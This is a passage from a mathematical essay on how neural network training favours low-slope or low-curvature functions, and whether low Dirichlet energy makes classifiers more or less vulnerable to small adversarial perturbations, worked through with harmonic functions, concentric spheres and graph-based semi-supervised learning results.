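For networks with one hidden layer, researchers know exactly which functions small weights favour. With a single input $x$, each hidden unit contributes $a\,[wx+b]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. This is flat on one side of a kink and has slope $aw$ on the other, so the unit changes the function's slope by $|aw|$. Doubling $w$ and $b$ while halving $a$ leaves the function unchanged. Among such rescalings, half the squared norm, $\tfrac12(a^2+w^2)$, is smallest when $|a|=|w|$, where it equals $|aw|$. Summed over the units, this minimum is the total change in the function's slope.

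Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved the full result for networks of unlimited width with no penalty on the biases. The smallest half squared norm that represents $f$, which can be called its weight cost, is

$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the total change of slope. The second term is needed because a straight line has no kinks but still takes units to build. For example, $x=[x]_+-[-x]_+$ has a weight penalty of 2. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) remove that term in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* by adding one linear unit whose weights are not penalised.

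Dirichlet energy depends on a function's slope, while the weight penalty depends on how much the slope changes. The functions below all pass through four training points: (−3, 2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 2).

| Function | Weight cost | Energy from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dots joined, constant beyond the end points | 4 | 4 |
| Dots joined, end lines continued | 2 | 8 |
| $\lvert x\rvert-1$ | 2 | 10 |

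Between the data points, joining neighbouring points with straight lines minimises both the Dirichlet energy and the weight penalty. It is the only function that minimises the energy, but others can match its weight penalty. For example, $|x|-1$ has the same weight penalty even though it dips to −1 in the middle, where the joined lines stay at 0. Outside the data, the energy is lowest when the function is constant, while the weight penalty is lowest when the end lines continue, with some exceptions. For just the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), the full line has a weight penalty of 2, while a line that turns flat on one side has a penalty of 1. With the extra linear unit, the full line has no penalty.

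Savarese and colleagues observed this freedom in trained networks. They fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units and a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but learned visibly different functions.

In one dimension, the two penalties match for narrow transitions. The ramp from −1 to +1 over a width $w$ has two kinks, each changing the slope by $2/w$, so its weight penalty is $4/w$, the same as its energy.

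The agreement ends in higher dimensions, where Ongie and colleagues show that the weight cost depends on the function's average profile along every direction. The cost is computed by integrating the function over the hyperplanes perpendicular to each direction, differentiating the resulting one-dimensional profile $d+1$ times, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and adding up the absolute values. It therefore depends more on smoothness as the dimension grows, whereas the energy involves only first derivatives in any dimension.

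Squeezing a bump to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its width without changing its height multiplies the network's first-layer weights by $1/\varepsilon$. The weight penalty is therefore multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$ in any dimension, as Ongie and colleagues also find. The squared gradient is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the volume by $\varepsilon^d$, so the energy is multiplied by $\varepsilon^{d-2}$. In ten dimensions, a bump one tenth as wide has ten times the weight penalty and one hundred-millionth of the energy. Weight decay in a two-layer network thus discourages the narrow spikes with which a low-energy function could fit isolated points, so it does not support the spike version of the boundary link.

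Training without weight decay can also lead to a penalty on curvature. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, studied very wide two-layer networks trained by full-batch gradient descent with squared loss and small steps. Each weight barely moves, and the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights, so training again ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. For networks with one input variable, after subtracting a suitable straight line from the data, they prove that the change from the initial function to the trained one has nearly the smallest possible integral of squared curvature. The distribution of the starting weights determines how much each region counts in this integral. If that distribution is uniform, all regions count equally and the change is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made of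 cubic pieces.

This penalty applies only to the change, so the initial function's energy can remain in places the data do not reach. The penalty also increases much faster with frequency than energy does. For suitable starting weights in $d$ dimensions, it multiplies the squared amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ by $k^{d+3}$, while energy multiplies it by $k^2$. Doubling the frequency quadruples the energy in any dimension, but multiplies Jin and Montúfar's penalty by 16 in one dimension and by 8,192 in ten. Gradient descent does favour smooth functions here, but it generally does not find the one with the lowest energy.

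### Separable data: growing weights, settling direction

Cross-entropy changes the picture once the network labels every training example correctly. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified example with a large logit margin $m$ is about $e^{-m}$. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps

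$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore approaches that of $\hat w$, the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point.

This happens because the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first has about 7 times as much influence as the second. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the first has about 55 times as much.

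For a linear model, this is a bias toward low energy relative to the margin. The energy is $\|w\|^2$, so $\hat w$ has the lowest energy of all classifiers whose margins are all at least 1. Equivalently, it minimises energy divided by the square of the smallest margin. The raw energy grows without limit, roughly as $(\log t)^2$. Doubling all the weights quadruples the energy without moving the boundary, so only the relative energy is informative about where the boundary lies.

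Training approaches the maximum margin extremely slowly. If the earlier training points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) now belong to different classes and training starts from $w=(0,10)$, the first weight grows roughly as $\log t$ while the second stays at 10. After a million steps the first weight is about 14, so the relative energy is $(14^2+10^2)/14^2\approx1.5$, compared with a minimum of 1. Reducing it to 1.01 would take about $e^{100}$ steps. The theorem holds in the limit, but the energy along off-data directions can remain substantial in any feasible training run.

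A little weight decay resolves this. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues that, as a weight penalty shrinks to zero, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty also approach the maximum-margin direction. With any fixed penalty, the weights stop growing and the second weight in the example decays to zero.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. An $L$-layer ReLU network without biases has this property. They study the normalised margin $\bar\gamma$, which is the smallest training margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. They prove that once the training loss is below a threshold, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases, and any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order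 (KKT) conditions for a maximum margin. A point can satisfy these conditions without being the maximum. The weight norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so if the direction converges, outputs and input gradients grow as $\log t$ at any depth.

For deeper networks, a larger normalised margin does not guarantee a lower relative energy. If $m$ is the smallest training margin, the ceiling on the input gradient gives

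$$\frac{1}{m^2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{L^L\,\bar\gamma^2}.$$

With a single layer the two sides are equal, which is the linear result. With more layers, increasing $\bar\gamma$ lowers the right side but not necessarily the left, and on some clustered data the two criteria lead to different classifiers.

The margin theory also describes a stage that ordinary training barely reaches. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and still rising slowly. A schedule that increased the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with the loss below $10^{-800}$.

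### How steep networks become

Measurements confirm that raw steepness rises during training. Khromov and Singh tracked the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input, which equals the largest input gradient anywhere. They couldn't search every input, so they used the largest gradient at the training points as a lower bound. They first trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 examples with 40 numbers each. Over four runs, the largest gradient grew 63-fold from initialisation at a width of 256 and 40-fold at a width of 65,536. Such large growth is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the weights of very wide networks barely change.

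The average gradient norm, which is closer to data-weighted energy, also grew. In the narrower network, it rose nearly fivefold between epochs 2,500 and 83,000, roughly as the 0.44 power of the number of epochs. If all the gradients grew by the same factor, the data-weighted energy rose about 22-fold.

Gradients also grew under the squared loss, where a perfect fit is possible at finite weights, so cross-entropy is not the only cause. A simpler reason is that these networks start almost flat and have to become steeper to separate the classes. Rising energy is therefore compatible with a preference for low energy among the functions that fit the data.

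The pattern held for ResNet50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. ResNet50's average gradient norm rose by roughly a fifth between epochs 60 and 90, even though it was trained with weight decay. The learning rate had dropped tenfold at epoch 60, and smaller steps permit greater steepness, which may explain part of the rise. On MNIST1D, Adam produced much larger gradients than SGD at the same nominal learning rate. Khromov and Singh suggest this is because Adam moves the weights further from where they started.

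Their experiments with wrong labels help to explain why Dherin and colleagues found lower energy when more labels were wrong. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled, and stopped when the loss gradient was very small or after 20,000 epochs. As the share of shuffled labels rose, the largest input gradient increased until the network could no longer fit the labels, then decreased. Dherin and colleagues measured energy when test accuracy was highest, so the two findings are consistent if memorising the wrong labels makes the function steep.

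Khromov and Singh also checked whether gradients are much larger between data points than at them. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a trained ResNet18 was steepest and measured the gradient at the midpoints of all pairs. The typical norm there was higher than across the training set, but less than twice as high. This is some evidence that data-weighted energy is representative of the space between images, although midpoints are a tiny sample of that space.

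None of these measurements divides by the margin. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) does this for a related quantity, the product of the layers' norms. The product grew throughout training, but declined when divided by the margin. This decline would be expected from a bias toward low relative energy, but the evidence is indirect because the product is a very loose upper bound in deep networks. There is little theory on this so far. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training as an open problem. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) models this evolution under SGD as the combined effect of the loss gradient and the noise from small batches, but it also tracks a bound built from the layers' norms.

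### Low frequencies first

Spectral bias is networks' tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on a sum of ten waves learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. The energy of a wave $A\sin(kx)$, its average squared slope, is $A^2k^2/2$, so a partly trained network that lacks the high frequencies has less energy than its target. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) mentions a learning time that scales as $k^2$ for certain shallow, very wide networks, the same power of $k$ as in the energy.

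Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns, but the proposal about adversarial examples is about the function it has learned by the end of training. Jin and Montúfar show precisely how the two are related in their wide networks. After $t$ steps, the network approximates the function that best balances fit against their curvature penalty, whose strength is proportional to $1/t$. Ten times as many steps cut the penalty's strength to a tenth, and in the limit the penalty affects only the choice among perfect fits. The finite steps of gradient descent probably don't cause spectral bias, since *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes the same order of learning under quite different optimisers, such as L-BFGS.

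Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that training changes that improved image classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A more accurate network may therefore have less energy near the data and more elsewhere.

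## What would the lowest-energy classifier look like?

None of the mechanisms described so far makes a network minimise Dirichlet energy exactly. The exact minimiser is still worth working out, because any boundary shape that low energy produces should be clearest there. Two classes are enough, with target scores of −1 and +1, and the label changes where the score is zero. Energy here means volume-weighted Dirichlet energy unless stated otherwise.

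### Harmonic functions

Suppose the score must equal −1 on one set of inputs and +1 on another, and is free everywhere else. Let $f$ be the function with the least energy, and let $g$ be any change to it that is zero on both sets. For any number $t$,

$$E(f+tg)=E(f)+2t\int\nabla f\cdot\nabla g\,dx+t^2E(g).$$

If the integral in the middle were not zero, a small $t$ of the right sign would lower the energy. It must therefore be zero for every $g$, and integration by parts turns this condition into

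$$\Delta f=\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}=0$$

at every point outside the two sets. Functions that satisfy this equation are harmonic. On a line the equation makes $f$ straight between neighbouring labelled points, which is the dot-joining function from the earlier table.

*Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust* (Kersting, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from an equivalent property. The value of a harmonic function at any point is its average over any ball centred there, provided the function is harmonic throughout the ball. So $f$ has no local maximum or minimum away from the labelled sets, and its scores therefore stay between −1 and +1. There also can't be an isolated pocket of class +1 that contains no labelled point. The score is zero on the edge of such a pocket, so setting it to zero throughout the pocket would fit the labels equally well with less energy.

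The lowest-energy classifier's output $f(x)$ is the average label reached by walks of tiny random steps that start at $x$ and stop at the first labelled point they meet. The decision boundary therefore consists of the inputs from which a walk is equally likely to reach either class first. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) uses this random-walk description for functions on graphs, and it also works in continuous space.

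The boundary therefore depends on how easily a random walk finds each class as well as on how far away each class is. Mathematicians measure how easily a random walk finds a set by its capacity, which is the least energy of a function that equals 1 on the set and falls to 0 far away. *Heating up decision boundaries* (2021), which applies these ideas to classifiers, notes that flattening a set into a large thin sheet without changing its volume makes a random walk more likely to hit it. The boundary lies close to a class that has much less capacity than the other.

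### Two parallel sheets

Let class −1 fill the plane $x_1=0$ and class +1 the plane $x_1=L$. The harmonic function between them is $f=2x_1/L-1$, with energy $4/L$ per unit of area, the same as the ramp in the first section. The boundary is at $x_1=L/2$, so every example has a robust radius of $L/2$. Moving the boundary toward either plane would reduce the robust radius of the examples on that plane, so this is the most robust position.

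The number of dimensions doesn't matter, because a random walk's sideways steps bring it no closer to either sheet. A classifier can therefore minimise energy and still be as robust as possible, so any fragility must come from the geometry of the classes.

### Two concentric spheres

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an artificial dataset by Gilmer and colleagues in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Let the inner sphere be class −1 and the outer sphere class +1. By symmetry, $f$ depends only on the distance $r$ from the centre. The area of a sphere in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the energy is proportional to

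$$\int_1^{1.3} f'(r)^2\,r^{d-1}\,dr .$$

The minimiser has $r^{d-1}f'(r)$ constant. For three or more dimensions this gives

$$f(r)=-1+2\,\frac{1-r^{2-d}}{1-1.3^{2-d}},$$

which is zero where $r^{2-d}$ is the average of its values on the two spheres. In three dimensions the condition is $1/r=(1+0.769)/2$, so $r=1.130$. In 500 dimensions $1.3^{-498}$ is negligible, so $r=2^{1/498}=1.0014$. In two dimensions a logarithm replaces the power, and the boundary lies at $\sqrt{1.3}$.

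| Dimensions | Radius of boundary | Robust radius, inner class | Robust radius, outer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.140 | 0.140 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 1.130 | 0.130 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 1.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 1.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.2929 |
| 500 | 1.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.2986 |

A boundary halfway between the spheres would give both classes a robust radius of 0.15. In 500 dimensions, the lowest-energy classifier gives the inner class less than 1% of that radius and the outer class almost double it. For large $d$, the inner class's robust radius is about $0.69/(d-2)$, so doubling the dimension roughly halves it.

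Nearly all the volume between the spheres lies close to the outer one, where any slope adds a great deal of energy, so the minimiser makes its whole transition near the inner sphere. In 500 dimensions, its slope there is 996, compared with 6.7 for a score that rises evenly across the gap. At a radius of 1.01 the score is already 0.986, so the function gives slightly altered inner examples the wrong label with high confidence. Even the best function with its boundary halfway between the spheres has about $4\times10^{29}$ times as much energy as the minimiser.

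This case shows that a function with the lowest possible energy can still be very steep at its worst point. It also counts against the general claim by Kersting and colleagues that harmonic functions should have minimal adversarial weakness. Their measure of departure from harmonic behaviour, anharmoniticity, compares a model's score at a point with its average over a small ball around that point. On a wine dataset, anharmoniticity was higher for overfitted models than for well-fitted ones, at 0.051 against 0.014 for decision trees and 0.027 against 0.016 for neural networks. For a two-class model, the measure is proportional to the length of the decision boundary, so it detects convoluted boundaries but would miss a simple one that lies too close to one class, as in the spheres.

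We need experiments to determine whether networks trained on the spheres place their boundaries this way. The calculation also assumes that every point on each sphere is labeled, whereas a training set contains only finitely many points.

### Isolated labelled points

Take one labelled point in three dimensions. Let the score be 1 within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it and $\varepsilon/r$ further out, which is harmonic and falls to zero far away. The slope outside the ball is $\varepsilon/r^2$ in size, so the energy is

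$$\int_\varepsilon^\infty\frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^4}\,4\pi r^2\,dr=4\pi\varepsilon .$$

In three dimensions, this energy is 1.26 for a spike of radius 0.1 and 0.013 for one of radius 0.001. It approaches zero as the radius shrinks, so a single point has zero capacity. In $d \ge 3$ dimensions the energy is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d-2}$. In two dimensions, the borderline case, a score that falls by 1 between distances $\varepsilon$ and 1 from the point has energy $2\pi/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 1.36 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and still 0.45 at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. In one dimension, narrow spikes do not have low energy, since a drop of 1 over a length $L$ has energy of at least $1/L$.

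In two or more dimensions, then, a function can fit any finite set of labels with almost no energy, by staying constant nearly everywhere and reaching each label with a narrow spike. Strictly speaking there is no minimiser, because no continuous function that fits both labels has zero energy. Fixing the labels on small balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training points restores one. If the balls lie far apart in three dimensions and the background score is $c$, the energy is approximately

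$$4\pi\varepsilon\sum_i(y_i-c)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of point $i$. The best $c$ is the average label.

For example, 60 points of class +1 and 40 of class −1 give a background score of 0.2, so almost every input is labeled +1. Around a point of class −1, the score is about $0.2-1.2\,\varepsilon/r$, which reaches zero at $r=6\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, each class −1 example has a robust radius of 0.006. An attacker would struggle to change the label of a class +1 example, because the only inputs labeled −1 are within 0.006 of one of the 40 class −1 points.

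The nearly constant background still contains some information. In unbounded space of three or more dimensions, the score differs from $c$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon^{d-2}\sum_i\frac{y_i-c}{\|x-x_i\|^{d-2}} .$$

In 100 dimensions, a training point 10% further away than another has about 1/11,000 as much influence on this sum. The nearest training point therefore often determines whether the score is above or below $c$. If the classifier compared the score with $c$ instead of zero, it would resemble a nearest-neighbour rule, whose boundaries lie halfway between examples of different classes. Some of the fragility therefore comes from using zero as the threshold.

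In high dimensions, even a large sample from a sphere has far less capacity than the full sphere. A million balls of radius 0.1 centred on the inner sphere in 500 dimensions have at most $10^6\times0.1^{498}=10^{-492}$ of the sphere's capacity. A learner that minimised energy on such a sample would produce spikes, not a boundary at the sphere of radius 1.0014. To get that boundary, something other than energy has to make the learner treat the whole inner sphere as one class.

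### Where researchers have proved the collapse into spikes

The collapse is well known in semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. One standard method, Laplacian learning, builds a graph by connecting examples that lie close together, with a weight $W_{ij}$ on each connection. It then keeps the known labels fixed and chooses the other scores $u_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2 .$$

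This is Dirichlet energy on a graph, and each unlabelled score in the solution is a weighted average of its neighbours' scores.

Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied the case where the number of labels stays fixed while the number of unlabelled points grows. If the graph's connections become shorter as points are added, its energy approaches $\int\|\nabla u\|^2\mu(x)^2\,dx$, where $\mu$ is the density of the data. They proved that in two or more dimensions there are functions that match every label, tend to a constant everywhere else and have energy tending to zero. Above two dimensions, their construction uses cones of radius $\varepsilon$ at labelled points, with energy at most $\mu_{\max}^2V_d\,\varepsilon^{d-2}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest density and $V_d$ is the volume of the unit ball. Penalising errors on the labels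 instead of forbidding them does not rule out these functions, because they make no errors there.

The collapse also appears in small experiments. Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, with centres 4 units apart, and labelled two points in each. The solution was almost flat, and its sign was wrong for 45% of the points, although a well-chosen threshold gave sensible labels. When they stopped an iterative solver after 1,000 rounds, before it had converged, the sign was wrong for only 17.1% of the points. Here a less exact minimiser was a better classifier, which matters when comparing energy minimisation with networks that stop training early.

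Raising the exponent in the energy from 2 to $p$ can prevent spikes. The integral of $\|\nabla f\|^p$ over a spike of radius $\varepsilon$ scales as $\varepsilon^{d-p}$, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks it tends to zero when $p<d$ but grows without limit when $p>d$. Slepčev and Thorpe (2017), in *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that $p>d$ is not enough on a graph. With $n$ points and a connection radius $\ell$, a function that scores one point 1 and all others 0 has energy of order $1/(n\ell^p)$. Unless $\ell$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/p}$, the solution approaches a constant as $n$ grows, except for spikes at the labeled points. The radius must also stay large enough to keep the graph connected.

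For images, $p>d$ is very demanding, since $d$ is the number of pixels, or at least the number of directions in which the images vary. As $p$ grows, the penalty comes to depend only on the steepest slope, and Crook, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *PDE-Inspired Algorithms for Semi-Supervised Learning on Point Clouds*, point out that it then loses its sensitivity to the density of the data. Avoiding spikes in this way is close to limiting the Lipschitz constant, which promotes robustness directly and is quite different from minimising the average squared slope.

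More labels help too, and Calder and colleagues established how many are necessary. If a share $\beta$ of the points has labels, the solution collapses when $\beta$ is much smaller than $\ell^2$. When $\beta$ is much larger than $\ell^2$, the solution approaches the intended harmonic function, with an error of about $\ell/\sqrt\beta$ up to logarithmic factors. Both results also require a dense enough graph. The random walk explains the threshold. A walk with steps of length $\ell$ takes about $1/\beta$ steps to reach a labeled point, and in that time it travels a distance of about $\ell/\sqrt\beta$. With $\ell=0.01$ and labels on 1% of points, that distance is 0.1, so each score is an average of nearby labels. With one label per million points, the distance is 10, so on a square of side 1 the walk's starting point has little effect on which label it reaches first.

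These results concern a fixed, finite number of dimensions. Zhong, Korolev and Thorpe (2026), in *Large Data Limits of Laplace Learning for Gaussian Measure Data*, took a first step toward infinite dimensions, a natural setting for modelling signals or images at ever finer resolution. They proved that the graph energy of a given smooth function converges, but not that the minimisers do. They say it is unclear whether a finite number of labels determines a sensible solution in infinite dimensions, except when one limits the Lipschitz constant.

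Their experiments also suggest that the choice of distance matters a great deal at high resolution. They labelled 20 of 200 noisy signals and varied the resolution from 10 to 640 values per signal. Errors increased with resolution under Euclidean distance but stayed low at every resolution under a distance that gave less weight to high frequencies.

Researchers have proposed several other remedies. Belkin and Niyogi restrict the solution to a few of the smoothest patterns on the graph, its leading eigenvectors, which cannot form narrow spikes. Slepčev and Thorpe suggest fixing each label on a small neighbourhood, and others strengthen the connections near labelled points. According to *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026), Poisson learning considers only short walks on the graph, so where a walk ends depends more on where it started. *Large Data and Zero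 Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues, 2018) analyses penalties that use a power $\alpha$ of the graph Laplacian, the matrix behind the graph energy. This remedy requires $\alpha>d/2$, whereas Dirichlet energy corresponds to $\alpha=1$.

*A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that with one label per class on MNIST, ordinary Laplacian learning is near chance, while Poisson learning and versions of Laplacian learning with larger exponents exceed 90% accuracy. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) also cites numerical results in which exponents above 2 work better when labels are scarce.

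### Which features could carry over to networks

A classifier made of spikes would be right only about half the time on a balanced two-class test set, so no network that generalises can be close to the pure energy minimiser on isolated points.

This may be because training, at least in the shallow networks discussed in the previous section, seems to favour functions that are smoother than low energy alone requires. Raising the Laplacian to the power $\alpha$ multiplies the squared amplitude of a wave of frequency $k$ by $k^{2\alpha}$, so Dunlop and colleagues' condition requires an exponent above $d$. Jin and Montúfar's penalty for very wide two-layer networks meets this condition, with an exponent of $d+3$. The weight penalty for a two-layer network also rises as a spike narrows.

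Another version of the spike picture allows good test accuracy. Suppose the data lie on a surface within the input space, with $k$ off-data directions at each point. If $k$ is at least 2, the whole surface has zero capacity, just as a point does in two or more dimensions. The simplest example is a line in three-dimensional space. A score that falls by 1 between distances $\varepsilon$ and 1 from the line can have energy as low as $2\pi/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ per unit of length, which tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. So a function can label every point on the surface correctly and return to a constant just off it, with almost no energy.

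Such a function would classify new examples from the surface correctly, but small changes that move them off the surface would make it misclassify them. This seems to be the most promising form of the proposal for images, which probably vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels. However, it has a serious gap, because this ridge-shaped function does not have lower energy than separate spikes at the training points. Something other than low energy must therefore explain the correct labels between those points.

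Data-weighted energy leads to different conclusions, because it counts slopes only where there are data. In one dimension, put labels at 0 and 1 and let the data density be 1 everywhere except between 0.2 and 0.3, where it is 0.1. The minimiser's slope is inversely proportional to the weight. Laplacian learning weights by the squared density, which puts 92% of the rise in the sparse stretch and the boundary at 0.253. A network's data-weighted energy uses the density itself, which puts 53% of the rise there and the boundary at 0.275. Both boundaries lie in the sparse stretch, well away from the midpoint at 0.5.

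If the gap between the classes contains no data, data-weighted energy does not determine where the boundary falls. On the concentric spheres, a score that is flat at radii 1 and 1.3 has zero data-weighted energy whether its boundary is at 1.0014, 1.15 or 1.2999. The inner class is therefore predicted to be fragile only if training favors low volume-weighted energy, but most of the experiments on training measured data-weighted energy.

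A classifier that minimises data-weighted energy should also be insensitive to very small off-data changes, whereas one that minimises volume-weighted energy can have a score that falls steeply as soon as an input leaves the data. The fragility to changes in inserted constant pixels is compatible with low volume-weighted energy, but it could also come from initial weights that training never changed.

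The analysis by Barati and colleagues stops short of these cases. They show that minimising the expected loss plus half the energy leads to

$$\Delta h(x)=\mu(x)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial h}(x,h),$$

so the learned function $h$ is harmonic wherever there are no data or the loss has no slope. With a finite training set the right-hand side is concentrated at isolated points. They replace it with an unknown function that does not depend on $h$, which sets aside the question of spikes. They also acknowledge that training points do not generally lie on the boundary of the input domain, and propose adding dimensions so that they do. But as they note, the resulting function need not be harmonic on the original inputs.

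### Testable predictions

If trained networks resemble low-energy functions closely enough for the proposal to work, some or all of the following should hold:

1. The boundary between two flat, parallel classes lies halfway. When one class surrounds another, the boundary lies close to the inner class, and closer as the dimension grows. On the spheres, the inner robust radius should be about $0.69/(d-2)$, and nearly all successful small attacks should start from the inner class. This prediction requires low volume-weighted energy.

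2. Classes with fewer or more thinly spread examples have smaller robust radii. Attacks that turn a rare class into a common one should need smaller changes than attacks in the other direction.

3. Away from the data, scores lie between those of the training examples and move toward their average. Very confident scores on inputs far from any training example would count against a low-energy bias. Anharmoniticity should be close to zero in these regions.

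4. Every connected region with a given label contains a training example of that class. Pockets of error with no training example in them, as Szegedy and colleagues originally proposed, would contradict this.

5. If the relevant energy is data-weighted, boundaries run through sparse regions and the steepest slopes are there. The exact position of a boundary within an empty gap should vary from one training run to another unless some other bias determines it.

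6. With low volume-weighted energy, the shortest successful attacks can point mainly in off-data directions. With low data-weighted energy, the score should hardly respond to very small changes in those directions, even if it falls steeply a little further out.

7. Among networks that fit the same data equally well, those with lower energy show these features more strongly. In particular, lowering the energy of networks trained on the spheres should move their boundaries inward and make the inner class easier to attack. If it has the opposite effect, the spheres calculation does not describe how training produces fragile networks.

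## Does low energy make a function easier or harder to attack?

Low energy usually makes a function harder to attack if its scores stay the same size. This follows almost directly from the definition of the input gradient. It is a problem for the proposal, which requires low energy to make a function easier to attack.

### Margin divided by gradient

Take a two-class score $f$ and an input $x$ that an attacker changes by a small vector $v$. The score changes by approximately $v\cdot\nabla_x f(x)$. Among all changes of length $\delta$, the most damaging one points straight along or against the gradient, and it moves the score by about $\delta\|\nabla_x f(x)\|$. The label changes when the score crosses zero, so the robust radius is roughly

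$$r(x)\approx\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|}.$$

With more than two classes, the logit margin replaces $|f(x)|$ and the margin's gradient replaces the gradient of $f$. Halving the gradient doubles the radius and quarters the squared gradient, whose average is the energy.

For a linear classifier the formula is exact, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. For other functions the gradient can change on the way to the boundary, so a guarantee requires a limit on steepness everywhere nearby. If the vector of all scores changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, no input change shorter than the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$ can alter the label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this as the standard certificate. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because one input change can lower the correct class's score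 while raising another's.

Squaring the first-order change and averaging over inputs turns this into a statement about energy. Dohmatob and Bietti, in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, prove that

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\delta}|f(x+v)-f(x)|^2\Big]=\delta^2\,\mathbb E_x\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The expectation on the right is the energy weighted by the input distribution. If the energy is 4 and attacks have size 0.1, the mean squared change in the output is about 0.04, so a typical output moves by about 0.2.

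Energy measures the strength of attacks tailored to each input. The strength of an attack that adds the same change to every input also depends on how closely the gradients at different inputs align. Dohmatob and Bietti measure this with the largest eigenvalue of the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$, whose trace is the energy. In 100 dimensions, a function with energy 1 whose gradient always has the same direction is as vulnerable to one shared change as to tailored ones. If the energy is still 1 but the gradients spread evenly over all directions, the mean squared effect of a shared change is a hundredth as large.

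### Stable but wrong

Dohmatob and Bietti also found a setting in which lower energy comes at a precise cost in accuracy. The inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and the target is a quadratic function, $x^{\top}Bx$ plus a constant. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs, and it trains by SGD on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. It learns the $m$ components of $B$ with the largest eigenvalues and misses the rest. Divide its test error by the error of always answering zero, and its energy by the energy of the target. When $d$ and $m$ are both large,

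$$\text{normalised test error}+\text{normalised energy}\;\to\;1 .$$

For example, if the learned components account for 70% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, the normalised error is 0.3 and the normalised energy is 0.7. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1 and an energy of 0.

The underfitted network is more stable than the true function because it lacks some of the true function's variation. Its normalised error and normalised energy add up to exactly 1 because the target is purely quadratic. For Gaussian inputs, a function's degree-$k$ polynomial part, uncorrelated with all lower degrees, contributes $k$ times its variance to the energy. Each component missing from a quadratic target therefore removes the same share of the energy as of the variance. If half the target's variance were linear and half cubic, a model that learned only the linear part would have a normalised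 error of 0.5 and a normalised energy of 0.25, which add up to 0.75.

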